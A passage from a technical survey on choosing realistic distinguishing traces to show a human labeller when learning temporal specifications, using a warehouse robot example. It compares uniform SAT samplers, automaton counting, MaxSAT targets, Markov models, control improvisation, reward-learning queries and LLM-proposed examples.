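Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, reached a different verdict with five statistical tests. One compares how often each variable is true in the sample with how often it is true among all solutions. For the robot, a uniform sampler should put a delivery at step 3 in 18 of every 23 draws. Another counts repeated solutions, having chosen the sample size so that a uniform sampler would produce about ten repeats. On their main set of formulas, only UniGen3 passed everything:

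| Sampler | Formulas on which Barbarik accepted it, of 50 | Statistical tests passed, of 5 | Median repeats | Mean repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| CMSGen | 50 | 0 | 32 | 77,232 |
| STS | 14 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| QuickSampler | 0 | 0 | 5 | 488 |
| SPUR | used as the trusted sampler | 1 | 12 | 34 |

The two verdicts on CMSGen are compatible because Barbarik's guarantee of rejection covers only samplers that are very far from uniform. The distance is the sum, over all solutions, of the absolute differences between the sampler's probabilities and the uniform ones. This sum is always below 2, and Golia and colleagues set the threshold for "far" at 1.8. A sampler that drew evenly from only a tenth of the solutions would score exactly 1.8. One that drew evenly from only three of the robot's 23 traces would score 1.74, so Barbarik might still reject it but isn't guaranteed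 to.

Zeyen and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They combined the results across formulas so that a sampler can fail because of clear bias on a few of them. CMSGen's very high mean number of repeats shows that it was badly biased on some formulas. Its median of 32 is milder, about what a sampler would produce by drawing evenly from a third of the solutions. The choice of formulas also favored UniGen3, because the main set contains only formulas from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 samples within ten minutes.

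The result for SPUR affects Barbarik, because Golia and colleagues used SPUR as the trusted sampler. SPUR's algorithm has been proven uniform, but the program could still contain mistakes.

### Counting completions

If both candidates are small enough to turn into an automaton, a tool can sample traces exactly, without a SAT solver. An automaton reads a trace step by step and keeps only the information it needs to decide whether to accept it. Its states can be the pairs of remaining requirements that Roy and Huang's search tracks, which gives five states for "A accepts and B rejects".

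Let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q when the next step of the trace is a. Let Nₖ(q) be the number of ways to add k more steps from state q and finish with a distinguishing trace. Then:

- N₀(q) = 1 if the trace may end in q, and 0 otherwise.
- Nₖ(q) = the sum of Nₖ₋₁(δ(q, a)) over all possible steps a.

For the robot, a can be nothing, a pickup, a delivery or both. The recurrence gives these counts:

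| State | A still requires | B still requires | N₀ | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | 0 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Waiting | a delivery | a delivery before the next pickup | 0 | 1 | 6 | 28 |
| Split | nothing | a delivery before the next pickup | 1 | 2 | 7 | 29 |
| Broken, waiting | a delivery | the impossible | 0 | 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Broken, satisfied | nothing | the impossible | 1 | 3 | 11 | 43 |

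To draw a trace of length three, the tool begins at the start state with three steps left. It chooses each step with probability Nₖ₋₁(δ(q, a)) / Nₖ(q), the share of completions that begin with that step. A first step with no events or only a delivery leads back to the start state, which has 5 completions of length two. A pickup alone leads to "waiting", which has 6, and both events together lead to "split", which has 7. The four possible first steps therefore have probabilities 5/23, 5/23, 6/23 and 7/23.

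The draw produces "pickup; pickup; deliver" with probability 6/23 × 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/23. Every other trace has the same probability, because each numerator cancels with the next denominator. Filling in the table of counts takes only one addition per state, possible step and trace length.

The automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each step, or the recurrence could count the same trace more than once. Long formulas can produce enormous automata, and SAT-based samplers may then be the only option. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (de Colnet, Meel and Mathur, 2026) studies a harder version, in which traces count as the same if they differ only in the order of independent events. This could suit a warehouse tool if it doesn't matter whether the lights go on just before or just after a pickup. Exact counting is intractable in general for this version,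 but the paper proves that near-uniform sampling remains efficient.

Sampling traces by counting them goes back at least to *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* (Denise, Gaudel and colleagues, 2006). *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2020) gave what appears to be the first method with proven guarantees for sequential circuits, which are circuits with memory. These circuits can have too many states to list, so the paper's tool, TraceSampler, stores the counts in compressed diagrams for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. It draws the first, middle and last states of a trace together, then the middle state of each half, and so on. In tests with traces of up to 256 steps, it was faster than both a version of UniGen and another SAT-based sampler on over 90 percent of the benchmarks.

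Chakraborty and colleagues also show why choosing inputs at random does not sample traces uniformly. In a small circuit with seven possible traces of four transitions, choosing every input by a coin toss gives some traces a probability of 1/16 and others 1/4. Biasing the coin differently in each state cannot fix this. To make two of the traces equally likely, the circuit would have to remain in a certain state with probability 1/2 at each step. Making all seven equally likely would then require the first transition to have probability 8/7, which is impossible.

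The counting method avoids the contradiction because its probabilities also depend on the number of steps left. In the start state, the robot does nothing with probability 5/23 when three steps remain and 1/5 when two remain. With one step left, it always acts, because if it did nothing, the trace could not separate the candidates.

### Faster samplers, and samplers for coverage

Much of the recent work on faster sampling is motivated by hardware testing, where engineers want millions of valid inputs for a circuit. *High-Throughput SAT Sampling* (Ardakani, Kang et al., 2025) replaces true and false with probabilities, so that a graphics processor can improve many candidate solutions at once by gradient descent. Its reported speed is 34 to 524 times that of earlier heuristic samplers. But the probabilities must be rounded back to true or false, and when solutions are rare, few of the rounded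 results satisfy the formula.

*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) goes back to random guesses followed by propagation. Its sampler, GPAP-S, runs thousands of such attempts in parallel on a graphics processor and discards any that reach a conflict. Depending on the benchmark, GPAP-S was on average 83 to 1,571 times as fast as CMSGen. It was slower on five circuits, where at most 0.41 percent of its attempts succeeded and learning from conflicts helped CMSGen.

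Barbarik accepted both GPAP-S and CMSGen on all 65 formulas in the comparison. Nadel and colleagues started with 92 formulas and sensibly kept only those on which Barbarik finished and also accepted SPUR, Barbarik's own trusted sampler. But they used the same threshold of 1.8, so the result shows only that GPAP-S is not wildly uneven. They offer no formal guarantee of uniformity.

Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2025) abandon uniformity as a goal in *Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions*, citing evidence that uniform samples are not consistently good at finding faults. Their tool, PanSampler, works on SMT formulas, which extend Boolean formulas with types such as fixed-width numbers and arrays. It aims for a small set of solutions in which each bit of each part of the formula is 0 at least once and 1 at least once, where possible. In each round it draws several candidates, keeps the one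 that most improves this coverage, and tries to improve it further with small changes. On real software, PanSampler needed 33 to 76 percent fewer test cases than other samplers to find as many faults.

Coverage is a poor goal when choosing which traces to ask a person about. Two of the robot's 23 traces together make every event variable true once and false once. In one, the robot picks up and delivers at step 1 and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing at step 1 and then picks up and delivers simultaneously twice in a row. Such extremes may be useful for testing, but a warehouse manager would have trouble judging either trace.

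### Choosing a few traces that differ

If a learner offers several traces for the same pair, for example to let the person choose which one to judge, it should avoid near-copies.

The usual measure of difference between two traces is the Hamming distance, the number of variables on which they disagree. A tool can choose a small, varied set from a pool by starting with one trace and repeatedly adding the trace whose nearest neighbour in the set is farthest away. This stops it from choosing two extreme traces that are almost identical.

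On the robot's 23 traces, the method finds the extremes. If it starts with "pickup; pickup; deliver", the farthest trace is "deliver; deliver; pickup and delivery", which differs on five of the six variables. If it instead looks for the two traces that are farthest apart, it never chooses the ordinary trace, because five pairs differ on all six variables and every trace in them has a simultaneous pickup and delivery.

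A rule against simultaneous events helps, but Hamming distance then shows another weakness. Seven distinguishing traces of length four obey the rule, including these four:

| First trace | Second trace | Variables that differ, of 8 | What changes for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup; pickup; deliver; nothing | nothing; pickup; pickup; deliver | 4 | everything happens one step later |
| pickup; pickup; deliver; nothing | pickup; pickup; pickup; deliver | 3 | the robot carries three parcels at once |
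| pickup; pickup; deliver; nothing | pickup; pickup; deliver; deliver | 1 | the robot delivers both parcels |

By this measure, a one-step delay is the largest difference and delivering the second parcel is the smallest. A better measure for the manager would compare the order of events, or the greatest number of parcels on board.

Irrelevant facts distort the distance even more. With 15 background variables, two traces of the same behaviour can differ on all 15 if the lighting, doors and alarms are set to opposite values, while differences in the events can add at most six. The tool should therefore leave background facts out of the distance unless it is varying them deliberately, for example to test whether one of them decides the label.

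### Uniform draws are rarely ordinary

Only one of the 23 traces is ordinary, so ten uniform draws have a 36 percent chance of including it, and a tool needs 68 draws for a 95 percent chance. Uniform sampling removes the solver's bias, but it gives typical traces no more weight than unusual ones.

Uniform sampling also favors questions that have many versions. Of the 23 traces, 16 are versions of the same question, with a pickup and a delivery together at step 3, so the manager sees this oddity in about 70 percent of draws. To give each kind of question an equal chance, the tool would have to group the traces by the partial trace that makes them distinguishing, then choose a group at random before choosing a trace from it.

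Length has the same effect. Of the 583 distinguishing traces with up to five steps, 451 have exactly five, so a uniform sampler usually returns a five-step trace. The tool can avoid this by fixing a short length before it samples.

The five background facts from the previous section give each of the 23 traces 32,768 versions. If no rules limit how the facts change, the alarm sounds in at least one of the three steps in seven out of eight draws, though in a real warehouse it may sound twice a year. The lights turn on or off during the trace in three out of four draws. If an ordinary trace is the double pickup with all five facts constant, the share of ordinary traces falls to 1 in 23,552.

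Feasibility rules alone don't make uniform draws typical, because they can't express that a possible trace is rare. For example, in a uniform draw of 20 steps with only the one-event rule, the robot picks up, delivers and does nothing about a third of the time each, in nearly random order.

### A pool to filter and rank

Sampling is most useful when the tool collects a pool of traces, removes unsuitable ones, and ranks the rest, instead of showing the manager the first draw. PanSampler's loop already works this way, so a learner could reuse it and replace the coverage score with one that rewards short traces, few events or similarity to a demonstration.

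The tool should add any rule it can write as clauses to the formula before it samples. If it instead filtered out traces with simultaneous events or changing background facts after sampling, it would need to draw about 70,000 traces of length three for a 95 percent chance of getting one ordinary trace. A fast sampler such as GPAP-S might manage that many, but adding a few clauses makes so many draws unnecessary. The sampler can then supply variety, and the ranking can handle preferences that are awkward to write as rules.

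The counting method can include the environment if each state also records what the robot's world allows next. With at most one event per step, so few short distinguishing traces remain that the tool can list and rank them all without sampling.

A pool used for ranking doesn't have to be sampled uniformly. CMSGen's bias does little harm if the pool still contains a few good questions, although a strongly biased sampler may miss them all. Uniformity matters more when the tool uses the pool to estimate how rare ordinary questions are. If 200 independent uniform draws contain no ordinary trace, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 1.5 percent of the distinguishing traces are ordinary, and the tool might ask about another pair of candidates first. With a biased sampler, the same 200 draws could come from a part of the solution set that has few ordinary traces, even if they are common elsewhere.

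These sampler studies measured speed, uniformity, coverage and fault detection, but none asked people to label the samples, so they can't show whether a pool leads to better labels. That depends largely on how the pool is ranked, which requires a standard of ordinary behaviour from outside the formula. TraceSampler can apply such a standard during sampling by giving some transitions more weight than others, but someone still has to supply the weights.

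## Pulling traces towards demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply the missing standard of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the manager has recorded the robot twice, once as "pickup; nothing; deliver" and once as "pickup; deliver; nothing; pickup; deliver". Candidates A and B both accept these recordings, so the recordings can't show which candidate is right, but they do show roughly how a working robot behaves. A tool can search for the distinguishing trace closest to a recording, or fit a probability model to the recordings and use it to choose a distinguishing trace. It can also use a model already trained on far more than two examples.

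### The nearest distinguishing trace

Cunha, Macedo and Guimarães (2014), in *Target Oriented Relational Model Finding*, extended Kodkod, the model finder on which Alloy runs, so that users can give it a target. A target is an ideal solution that may break the constraints, and the tool returns a valid solution that differs from it in as few facts as possible. One use they had in mind was repair. If an edit breaks a design rule, the repaired design should stay close to the old one. For the robot, the target is a demonstration:

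1. Take the distinguishing condition and the environment constraints as hard constraints.
2. Add one soft constraint per variable, asking it to keep its value from the demonstration. For "pickup; nothing; deliver", these are p₁, d₃, not p₂, not p₃, not d₁ and not d₂.
3. Find an assignment that meets every hard constraint and breaks as few soft ones as possible.

A MaxSAT solver, which optimizes over soft constraints, can do step 3 directly. An ordinary SAT solver can do it with a counter, by allowing zero changes, then at most one, and raising the limit until a solution exists. Zero changes fail here because the candidates agree about the demonstration. One change gives two solutions: adding a pickup at the trace's second step produces "pickup; pickup; deliver", and adding it at the third produces "pickup; nothing; pickup and delivery". The good question and an impossible one are equally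 close to the demonstration, so distance alone can't choose between them.

The example in Cunha and colleagues' paper also ends in a tie. Two software services on different machines have to share a machine, and moving either service to the other's machine scores the same.

A rule against simultaneous events breaks the robot's tie, but other ties remain. If the tool starts from the longer demonstration, four distinguishing traces are one change away, and two of them satisfy the rule. In one, the robot skips its first delivery ("pickup; nothing; nothing; pickup; deliver"). In the other, it picks up an extra parcel during the idle step ("pickup; deliver; pickup; pickup; deliver"). Weights could break this tie, and Macedo and colleagues added them to their later version of the method, but someone has to decide whether a missing delivery is a bigger change than an extra pickup.

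The method works best for background facts. If the log also records lights, doors and alarms, and neither candidate mentions them, the nearest trace copies them all from the demonstration, because changing any of them would increase the distance for no benefit. A single optimization therefore both chooses the events and fills in the don't-care variables. However, the method needs a demonstration of the same length as the trace, with its steps in the same places, because a one-step delay counts as several changes.

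For A against F d, the nearest trace makes a poor question. Erasing an event counts as one change, as does adding one. The idle trace, in which the robot does nothing, is therefore two changes from "pickup; nothing; deliver", whereas "pickup; deliver; pickup" is three changes away, so the tool returns the idle trace. If the tool also requires a pickup, "pickup; deliver; pickup" becomes the nearest trace that obeys the rule against simultaneous events.

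Speed should rarely be an obstacle. On a problem with 100 elements to color, five of which had to change, the best MaxSAT solver took about 17 seconds and was 5.8 times as fast as the counting method. With three or fewer elements to change, counting was slightly faster. MaxSAT was also less predictable, and one solver failed on most versions of a second problem. Questions for the manager tend to be one or two changes away from a demonstration, and counting works well at that distance. Existing tools offer little support, though. According to its documentation, the target mode of Forge, a modelling tool that builds on this work, is experimental and should not be used in the temporal version of the language.

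### The most probable trace

A tool can fit a model to all the demonstrations instead of comparing traces with one demonstration at a time. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the previous step. The tool estimates these probabilities by counting how often one kind of step follows another in the demonstrations.

The raw counts are useless here. The demonstrations never contain two pickups in a row or a simultaneous pickup and delivery, and each of the 23 distinguishing traces of length three contains one or the other, so all 23 would get probability zero. The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every count:

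| Previous step | Nothing | Pickup | Delivery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start of trace) | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nothing | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Pickup | 2/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Delivery | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The probability of a trace is the product of the entries along it. These are the three most probable of the 23:

| Trace | Calculation | Probability |
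|---|---|---|
| pickup; deliver; pickup and delivery | 3/6 × 3/7 × 1/5 | 0.043 |
| pickup; pickup; deliver | 3/6 × 1/7 × 3/7 | 0.031 |
| pickup; nothing; pickup and delivery | 3/6 × 2/7 × 1/6 | 0.024 |

The most probable trace is an impossible one, and adjusting the smoothing doesn't change that. If the tool adds α imaginary observations instead of one, the impossible trace is (3 + 4α)/(1 + 4α) times as probable as the good question. That ratio is 1.4 for α = 1, approaches 3 as α shrinks, and never falls to 1. The demonstrations show three steps that follow a pickup but only one that follows a delivery, so an imaginary observation adds more probability to an unseen event after a delivery. Smoothing therefore gives unseen events the most probability where there is the least data. The chain assigns probability to impossible events in the same way as to possible events that nobody happened to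 record, so feasibility has to be a hard constraint.

The chain does handle the idle trace better than distance does:

| | A against B | A against F d |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to "pickup; nothing; deliver" | "pickup; pickup; deliver" or "pickup; nothing; pickup and delivery" | "nothing; nothing; nothing" |
| Most probable under the chain | "pickup; deliver; pickup and delivery" | "pickup; deliver; pickup" |

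"Pickup; deliver; pickup" is about nine times as probable as three empty steps, because both demonstrations begin with a pickup and neither has two empty steps in a row. If each step can have at most one event, both methods return "pickup; pickup; deliver" for A against B, and the right-hand column does not change.

The tool should compare only traces of equal length, or add an "end of trace" symbol to the model. Each extra step multiplies a trace's probability by another factor below one, so the single-step trace with both events, which has a probability of 1/6, would rank above every longer trace.

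A fitted chain could also help choose which candidates to compare. Roy and Huang's learner can rank rivals by how often they disagree with its hypothesis on 200 sample traces, drawn either at random or from random behaviour in the environment. Sampling from the chain instead would measure disagreement on ordinary behaviour. With at most one event per step, the three-step traces on which A and F d disagree have a total probability of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for A and B. It makes sense for the learner to compare A with F d first, because an ordinary question that separates them is easier to find.

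### How much the model should remember

Seven distinguishing traces of length four have at most one event per step. The most probable, at 0.020, is "pickup; nothing; pickup; deliver". It is a good question, and it doesn't need smoothing because every pair of neighbouring steps in it occurs in the demonstrations.

The chain generates this trace only because it has a short memory. By the second pickup, it no longer has any record of the parcel already on board. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (2017) describes this as the general weakness of such models, noting that their sequences usually lack global structure. The weakness is useful for a tool that needs material for its queries.

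If the chain conditions on the previous two steps, falling back to one where the demonstrations contain no match, and runs without the smoothing, then both "pickup; nothing" and "nothing; pickup" can lead only to a delivery. The robot therefore delivers every parcel before it collects another, in traces of any length. This chain imitates the demonstrations better, but it never generates a trace that separates A from B, so it cannot supply a query to distinguish them.

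Musicians who generate melodies in the style of a few examples have a related problem. Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet observe in *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation* that chains with a long memory tend to replay chunks of their source, sometimes longer than the memory itself. One defence is to use a shorter context whenever the examples continue the longer one in only one way. Every two-step context in the robot's demonstrations has only one continuation, so this rule would restore the one-step chain and its double pickup.

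### Drawing traces in proportion to their probability

A tool that wants variety can sample from the fitted model instead of taking its top choice. The counting method for uniform sampling needs only a small change. Let Wₖ(q, a) be the total probability of all ways to add k more steps and end with a distinguishing trace, where q is the state of the automaton and a is the last step:

- W₀(q, a) = 1 if the trace may end in q, and 0 otherwise.
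- Wₖ(q, a) = the sum, over all possible steps b, of P(b | a) × Wₖ₋₁(δ(q, b), b).

The tool then picks each next step b with probability P(b | a) × Wₖ₋₁(δ(q, b), b) / Wₖ(q, a). This samples every distinguishing trace in proportion to its probability under the chain.

For the 23 traces of length three, this raises the chance of drawing "pickup; pickup; deliver" from 4 percent to 11 percent. The other 89 percent of draws still contain a simultaneous pickup and delivery. With at most one event per step and length four, all seven traces are reasonably sensible, and weighting mostly sorts them:

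| Trace | Share of weighted draws | Share of uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| pickup; nothing; pickup; deliver | 37% | 14% |
| pickup; pickup; deliver; nothing | 22% | 14% |
| pickup; pickup; nothing; deliver | 12% | 14% |
| pickup; pickup; deliver; deliver | 11% | 14% |
| pickup; pickup; pickup; deliver | 8% | 14% |
| nothing; pickup; pickup; deliver | 6% | 14% |
| deliver; pickup; pickup; deliver | 4% | 14% |

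Running the chain forwards and blocking only steps from which no distinguishing trace is reachable distorts the result, because this does not account for how likely each allowed step is to lead to such a trace. Under the one-event rule, the blocked chain begins with a delivery 20 percent of the time, and from there the only way to finish is "pickup; pickup; deliver". The strangest trace in the table would therefore appear in 20 percent of draws instead of 4 percent.

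*Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) gives a sharper example for models with a variable memory. A number sequence has to end in 4. One next number always leads to a 4, and the other does so one time in eleven. The second number should come up in 1 of 11 draws, but blocking alone produces it in 11 of 21. Looking ahead with a model that remembers only the last number is even worse, producing it in 99 percent of draws, because that model merges contexts that the real model distinguishes. The solution is for the look-ahead to track the same context as the real model, together with the state of the automaton. Only contexts that occur in the demonstrations need a state, so the calculation stays small when there are few demonstrations.

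Sampling can also include preferences that no demonstration shows. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (Pachet, 2026) multiplies the probability of each sequence x by exp(βR(x)), where R(x) measures how much of a chosen pattern x contains. The pattern becomes rarer when β is negative and more common when β is positive, and the sampling stays exact. If R counts the steps with a simultaneous pickup and delivery, β = −3 makes each such step about 20 times less likely relative to the alternatives. This raises the share of "pickup; pickup; deliver" among three-step draws from 11 percent to about 77 percent. The method suits a building with a handover point, where a robot occasionally picks up and delivers at the same time and a hard rule against doing so would be wrong.

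### Control improvisation

Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, let the user set limits on the distribution rather than fit one. The idea came from software that improvises on a jazz melody. The variations have to obey the harmony, stay recognizable, and differ from one performance to the next. The definition turns these into three conditions:

- Hard: every generated sequence belongs to a set I. For the robot, I contains the feasible traces of suitable length that separate the candidates.
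- Soft: with probability at least 1 − ε, the sequence also belongs to a smaller set A, such as the traces close to a demonstration.
- Randomness: every sequence in I has a probability between λ and ρ.

(The set A is unrelated to candidate A.) Whether all three can hold depends only on the sizes of the two sets. There must be enough sequences to share out the probability, but not too many, with 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ. Enough of them must be close to the demonstrations, with |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ. The rest must be few enough that each can receive at least λ without their total exceeding ε, so |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ.

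Of the 23 free traces of length three, two are one change from "pickup; nothing; deliver". If A contains only those two and no trace may appear more than a quarter of the time, A can account for at most half of the draws, so the tool must either use ε = 1/2 or relax the limit. With the seven feasible traces of length four, ε can be smaller. Five of them begin with a pickup, as both demonstrations do. If A contains those five, all the inequalities hold for ε = 0.1, λ = 0.04 and ρ = 0.25. The construction in Fremont and colleagues' proof then gives 4 percent to each of the two traces outside A and 18.4 percent to each of the five in A.

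The method runs in polynomial time if deterministic automata describe both sets. With nondeterministic automata, the problem is as hard as exact counting. For automata too large to write out, the paper uses SAT-based approximations.

Two related papers extend the conditions in ways that matter for robots. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015) describes how to learn some of the constraints from recorded behaviour and allows several soft conditions, each with its own error rate. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) requires the guarantees to hold however an adversarial environment behaves, including when people get in the robot's way.

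The soft condition is the method's weak point for a learner, because a trace either passes or fails it. The method doesn't rank the five traces in A, although in one of them the robot collects three parcels at once. Randomness is also less useful here than in music, because one label is enough to decide between two candidates. Randomness helps if the tool offers the manager a choice of traces, or if many people label traces for the same pair and should not all see the same one.

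### Realistic questions for reward learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, met the same trade-off when they replaced hand-written rewards with human judgments. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, synthesize the behaviour to ask about, much as a solver does. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

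1. Let an agent act at random and train a generative model p on the resulting trajectories.
2. Search for a trajectory τ that maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J(τ) scores how useful a label would be.
3. Have the user label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrain a neural network that predicts the labels.
4. Repeat with other choices of J. One favors trajectories on which several copies of the network disagree, two others favor very high or very low predicted reward, and the last favors novelty.

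The constant λ (unrelated to the probability bound in control improvisation) sets how heavily the search penalizes an unrealistic question. At zero, realism has no effect on the search. At the other extreme, written as λ = ∞ in the paper, every step has to follow from the last one under the learned model.

The best setting depended on the task. A small λ above zero worked best for classifying images of handwritten digits, and the strictest setting worked best in a car-racing game. In a navigation task, only λ = 0 worked, because a dangerous area lay far from where the agent started and realistic trajectories almost never reached it. The demonstrations didn't reach it either, so a reward model trained on them alone would not learn that the area was dangerous. It would also treat continuing past the goal as good. With unrestricted queries, the system learned to recognize every unsafe state.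 Methods that used only real trajectories recognized none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this contrast. When the agent started from the same place in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse.

All the users were simulated, so the experiments can't show whether realistic questions are easier for people to answer. Reddy and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that strange images of a racing car would be hard to label. But their simulated user labelled every image by a fixed rule, so the strict setting must have done best on the racing task for some other reason. The generative model also learned from random actions, so log p measures what the environment makes likely, and a robot that wanders aimlessly can score well. To measure typical behaviour, the model would have to learn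 from people's demonstrations or from the robot's working log.

### Language models that fill in and propose examples

Software testers have a version of this problem with strings. A test generator that needs a username may produce "|x45e*3q4+", which is valid but tiresome to read. One remedy is to score each string with a statistical language model, which estimates how likely the text is to occur in the real world, and to use the score as a secondary goal during the search. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests' Context-aware Inputs*, object that such a score doesn't depend on what the string is for. A city name, for example, is ordinary text but is confusing in an email address field.

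Their tool gives the program's source code to a large language model, which picks the kind of value each input needs from a fixed list, such as a person's name, a date or a web address. It identified the right kinds with 84 percent precision and 83 percent recall. When a standard test generator used these results to choose its strings, 90 percent of the strings suited their purpose, compared with 8 percent before and 68 percent in handwritten tests. The comparison with human testers is somewhat suspect, because the same tool guided the improved generator and graded it.

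For the robot, the solver fixes the two pickups and the delivery, and a language model fills in the don't-care variables with a believable aisle, parcel label and time of day. The model's choices don't change the question as long as the tool locks the values that matter and checks the result against the environment constraints.

A language model can also propose whole examples. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave GPT-5 a requirement in plain English, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and a small data model in Alloy. They asked for three examples that satisfy the requirement and three that violate it. When the prompt included a few sample test cases, 247 of 258 examples (96 percent) were valid. Without them, only 46 percent were valid, mostly because of syntax errors.

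Over three runs, 14 examples contradicted the intended meaning of the requirement, and 13 were supposed to be violations. Nine came from one rule, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students do, whereas the course staff meant professors who teach a course together. Such a misreading is an error when the examples serve as a test suite, but it is useful when the manager supplies the labels, because an example that a competent reader would judge wrongly is likely to be worth asking about.

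Believable examples don't necessarily separate the candidates. Cunha and Macedo tested GPT-5's examples on thousands of wrong specifications written by students. One example of each kind missed an average of 38 percent of the wrong specifications per requirement, three of each missed 10 percent, and five of each missed 6 percent. A brute-force search showed that, for most requirements, two of each could have caught them all. GPT-5 chose its examples without seeing the wrong specifications, while a solver searches directly for a disagreement between candidates. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model that doesn't know the candidates still has to rely on luck to find examples that separate them.

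A tool can easily combine the two approaches. It can ask a language model for twenty plausible traces, evaluate both candidates on each, and discard the traces on which the candidates agree. If none is left, it falls back on the solver. It can also have a language model rank a pool of traces from the solver. In either case, the question provably separates the candidates, and the language model affects only how the question looks. The study covered static data models rather than traces, so how well language models propose temporal examples has yet to be measured.

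*NeuroSTAR* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using traces to guide the refinement of candidate formulas. It builds automata that capture the differences among several candidates and generates the traces from these automata. It selects traces to cover as much of the disagreement as a fixed budget allows, with no preference for ordinary ones. This is sensible for a program that refines formulas, but a warehouse manager could find the same selection hard to work through.

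### What demonstrations of success leave out

The manager's two recordings contain three pickups. The fitted chain gives a probability of 1/7 to one pickup straight after another, entirely because of smoothing. More recordings would make the chain more accurate, but they might also make the question harder to find. If the recordings contained 300 pickups, none followed directly by another, that probability would fall to 1/304. A double pickup would then look very unusual, though the tool would still have no information about whether the manager would mind one.

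We can't answer this from the recordings because they show only successes. A behaviour can be missing because it's forbidden or because the occasion never arose, and a model fitted to the recordings gives it a low probability either way. If the manager wants B, they would reject every trace that separates A from B, so no demonstration would include one. A tool restricted to typical traces will therefore tend to avoid these questions and show behaviour the manager would accept. Nor can a low score under the fitted model replace a label, because treating low scores as rejections would rule out every new behaviour, including a harmless delivery of two parcels in a row.

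A log of ordinary work that includes mishaps would be a better source than exemplary demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues mention past failures as possible training data for their generative model. Nobody has to label the log, because it is used only to show what happens in the building.

The tool can also use the demonstrations to shape only the don't-care variables. The double pickup then stays in the question, and everything around it looks as it does in the demonstrations. The tool doesn't need to estimate how typical a double pickup is, which the demonstrations can't show.

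Staying close to the demonstrations can also make the questions repetitive. A learner that always starts from the same recording may show the manager ten variations on one short trip, even if every question separates two candidate formulas. Each answer eliminates one formula but may eliminate few others, and the manager may start to answer without looking at the traces.

The tool could rotate among recordings or penalize patterns from earlier questions. Pachet tested such a penalty on generated music. In continuations of 4,096 notes based on two pieces by Bach, the share of repeated eight-note patterns fell from 14 to 6.4 percent. The continuations also resembled the source slightly less, as the share of their two- and three-note patterns that occur in Bach's originals fell from 95.6 to 93.7 percent.

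## What happens when people label unnatural examples

All these remedies assume that people label odd examples badly. The best-known evidence comes from Lang and Baum, who reported in 1992 on a failed attempt to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits, using an algorithm that makes up its own examples and has a person label them. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes what went wrong. A typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and the people labeling it gave very inconsistent answers.

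The same approach had worked when a program supplied the labels. In earlier tests, Baum and Lang had the learner imitate a randomly generated network, which could label any input instantly and consistently. The learner handled problems on which ordinary training stalled at 90 percent accuracy after 150 hours of computing. Roy and Huang's simulated teacher could also label any input instantly and consistently.

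### Unnatural or ambiguous

*Learning using Local Membership Queries under Smooth Distributions* (Awasthi and Kanade, 2012) cites the digit experiment as evidence that people label unnatural examples less reliably. The paper studies learners that may ask only about points close to real examples. A tool might similarly look for the distinguishing trace nearest to a demonstration.

But a blur between two digits is ambiguous as well as unnatural. Angluin and colleagues cite cognitive psychology studies in which people were typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, and the algorithm kept querying that region. An image can also have one property without the other. A clear 5 surrounded by stray specks looks unnatural but is easy to label, while a hurried digit on a real envelope can be natural but impossible to read. The digit experiment doesn't show which property caused the problem.

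The distinction matters for the robot because every distinguishing trace lies on the boundary between two candidate formulas, but the manager may still have a firm opinion about a trace such as "pickup; pickup; deliver". If the lights also flicker during that trace, it becomes stranger but no more ambiguous.

When an example is too blurred for anyone to read, the right answer may be "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues define one kind of question that allows this answer and another in which the person may answer wrongly. When the person answers "I don't know", Angluin and colleagues let the final hypothesis classify the example either way, on the grounds that it can't matter much how a program reads something no person can read. A manager who must choose between accept and reject can't answer "I don't know", so the learner treats a guess as a firm label.

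### Checking strange inputs

The most detailed measurements come from software testing, where somebody has to work out what a program should do with each test input. *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data* (Afshan, 2013) compared readable inputs with the arbitrary-looking ones that a search normally produces.

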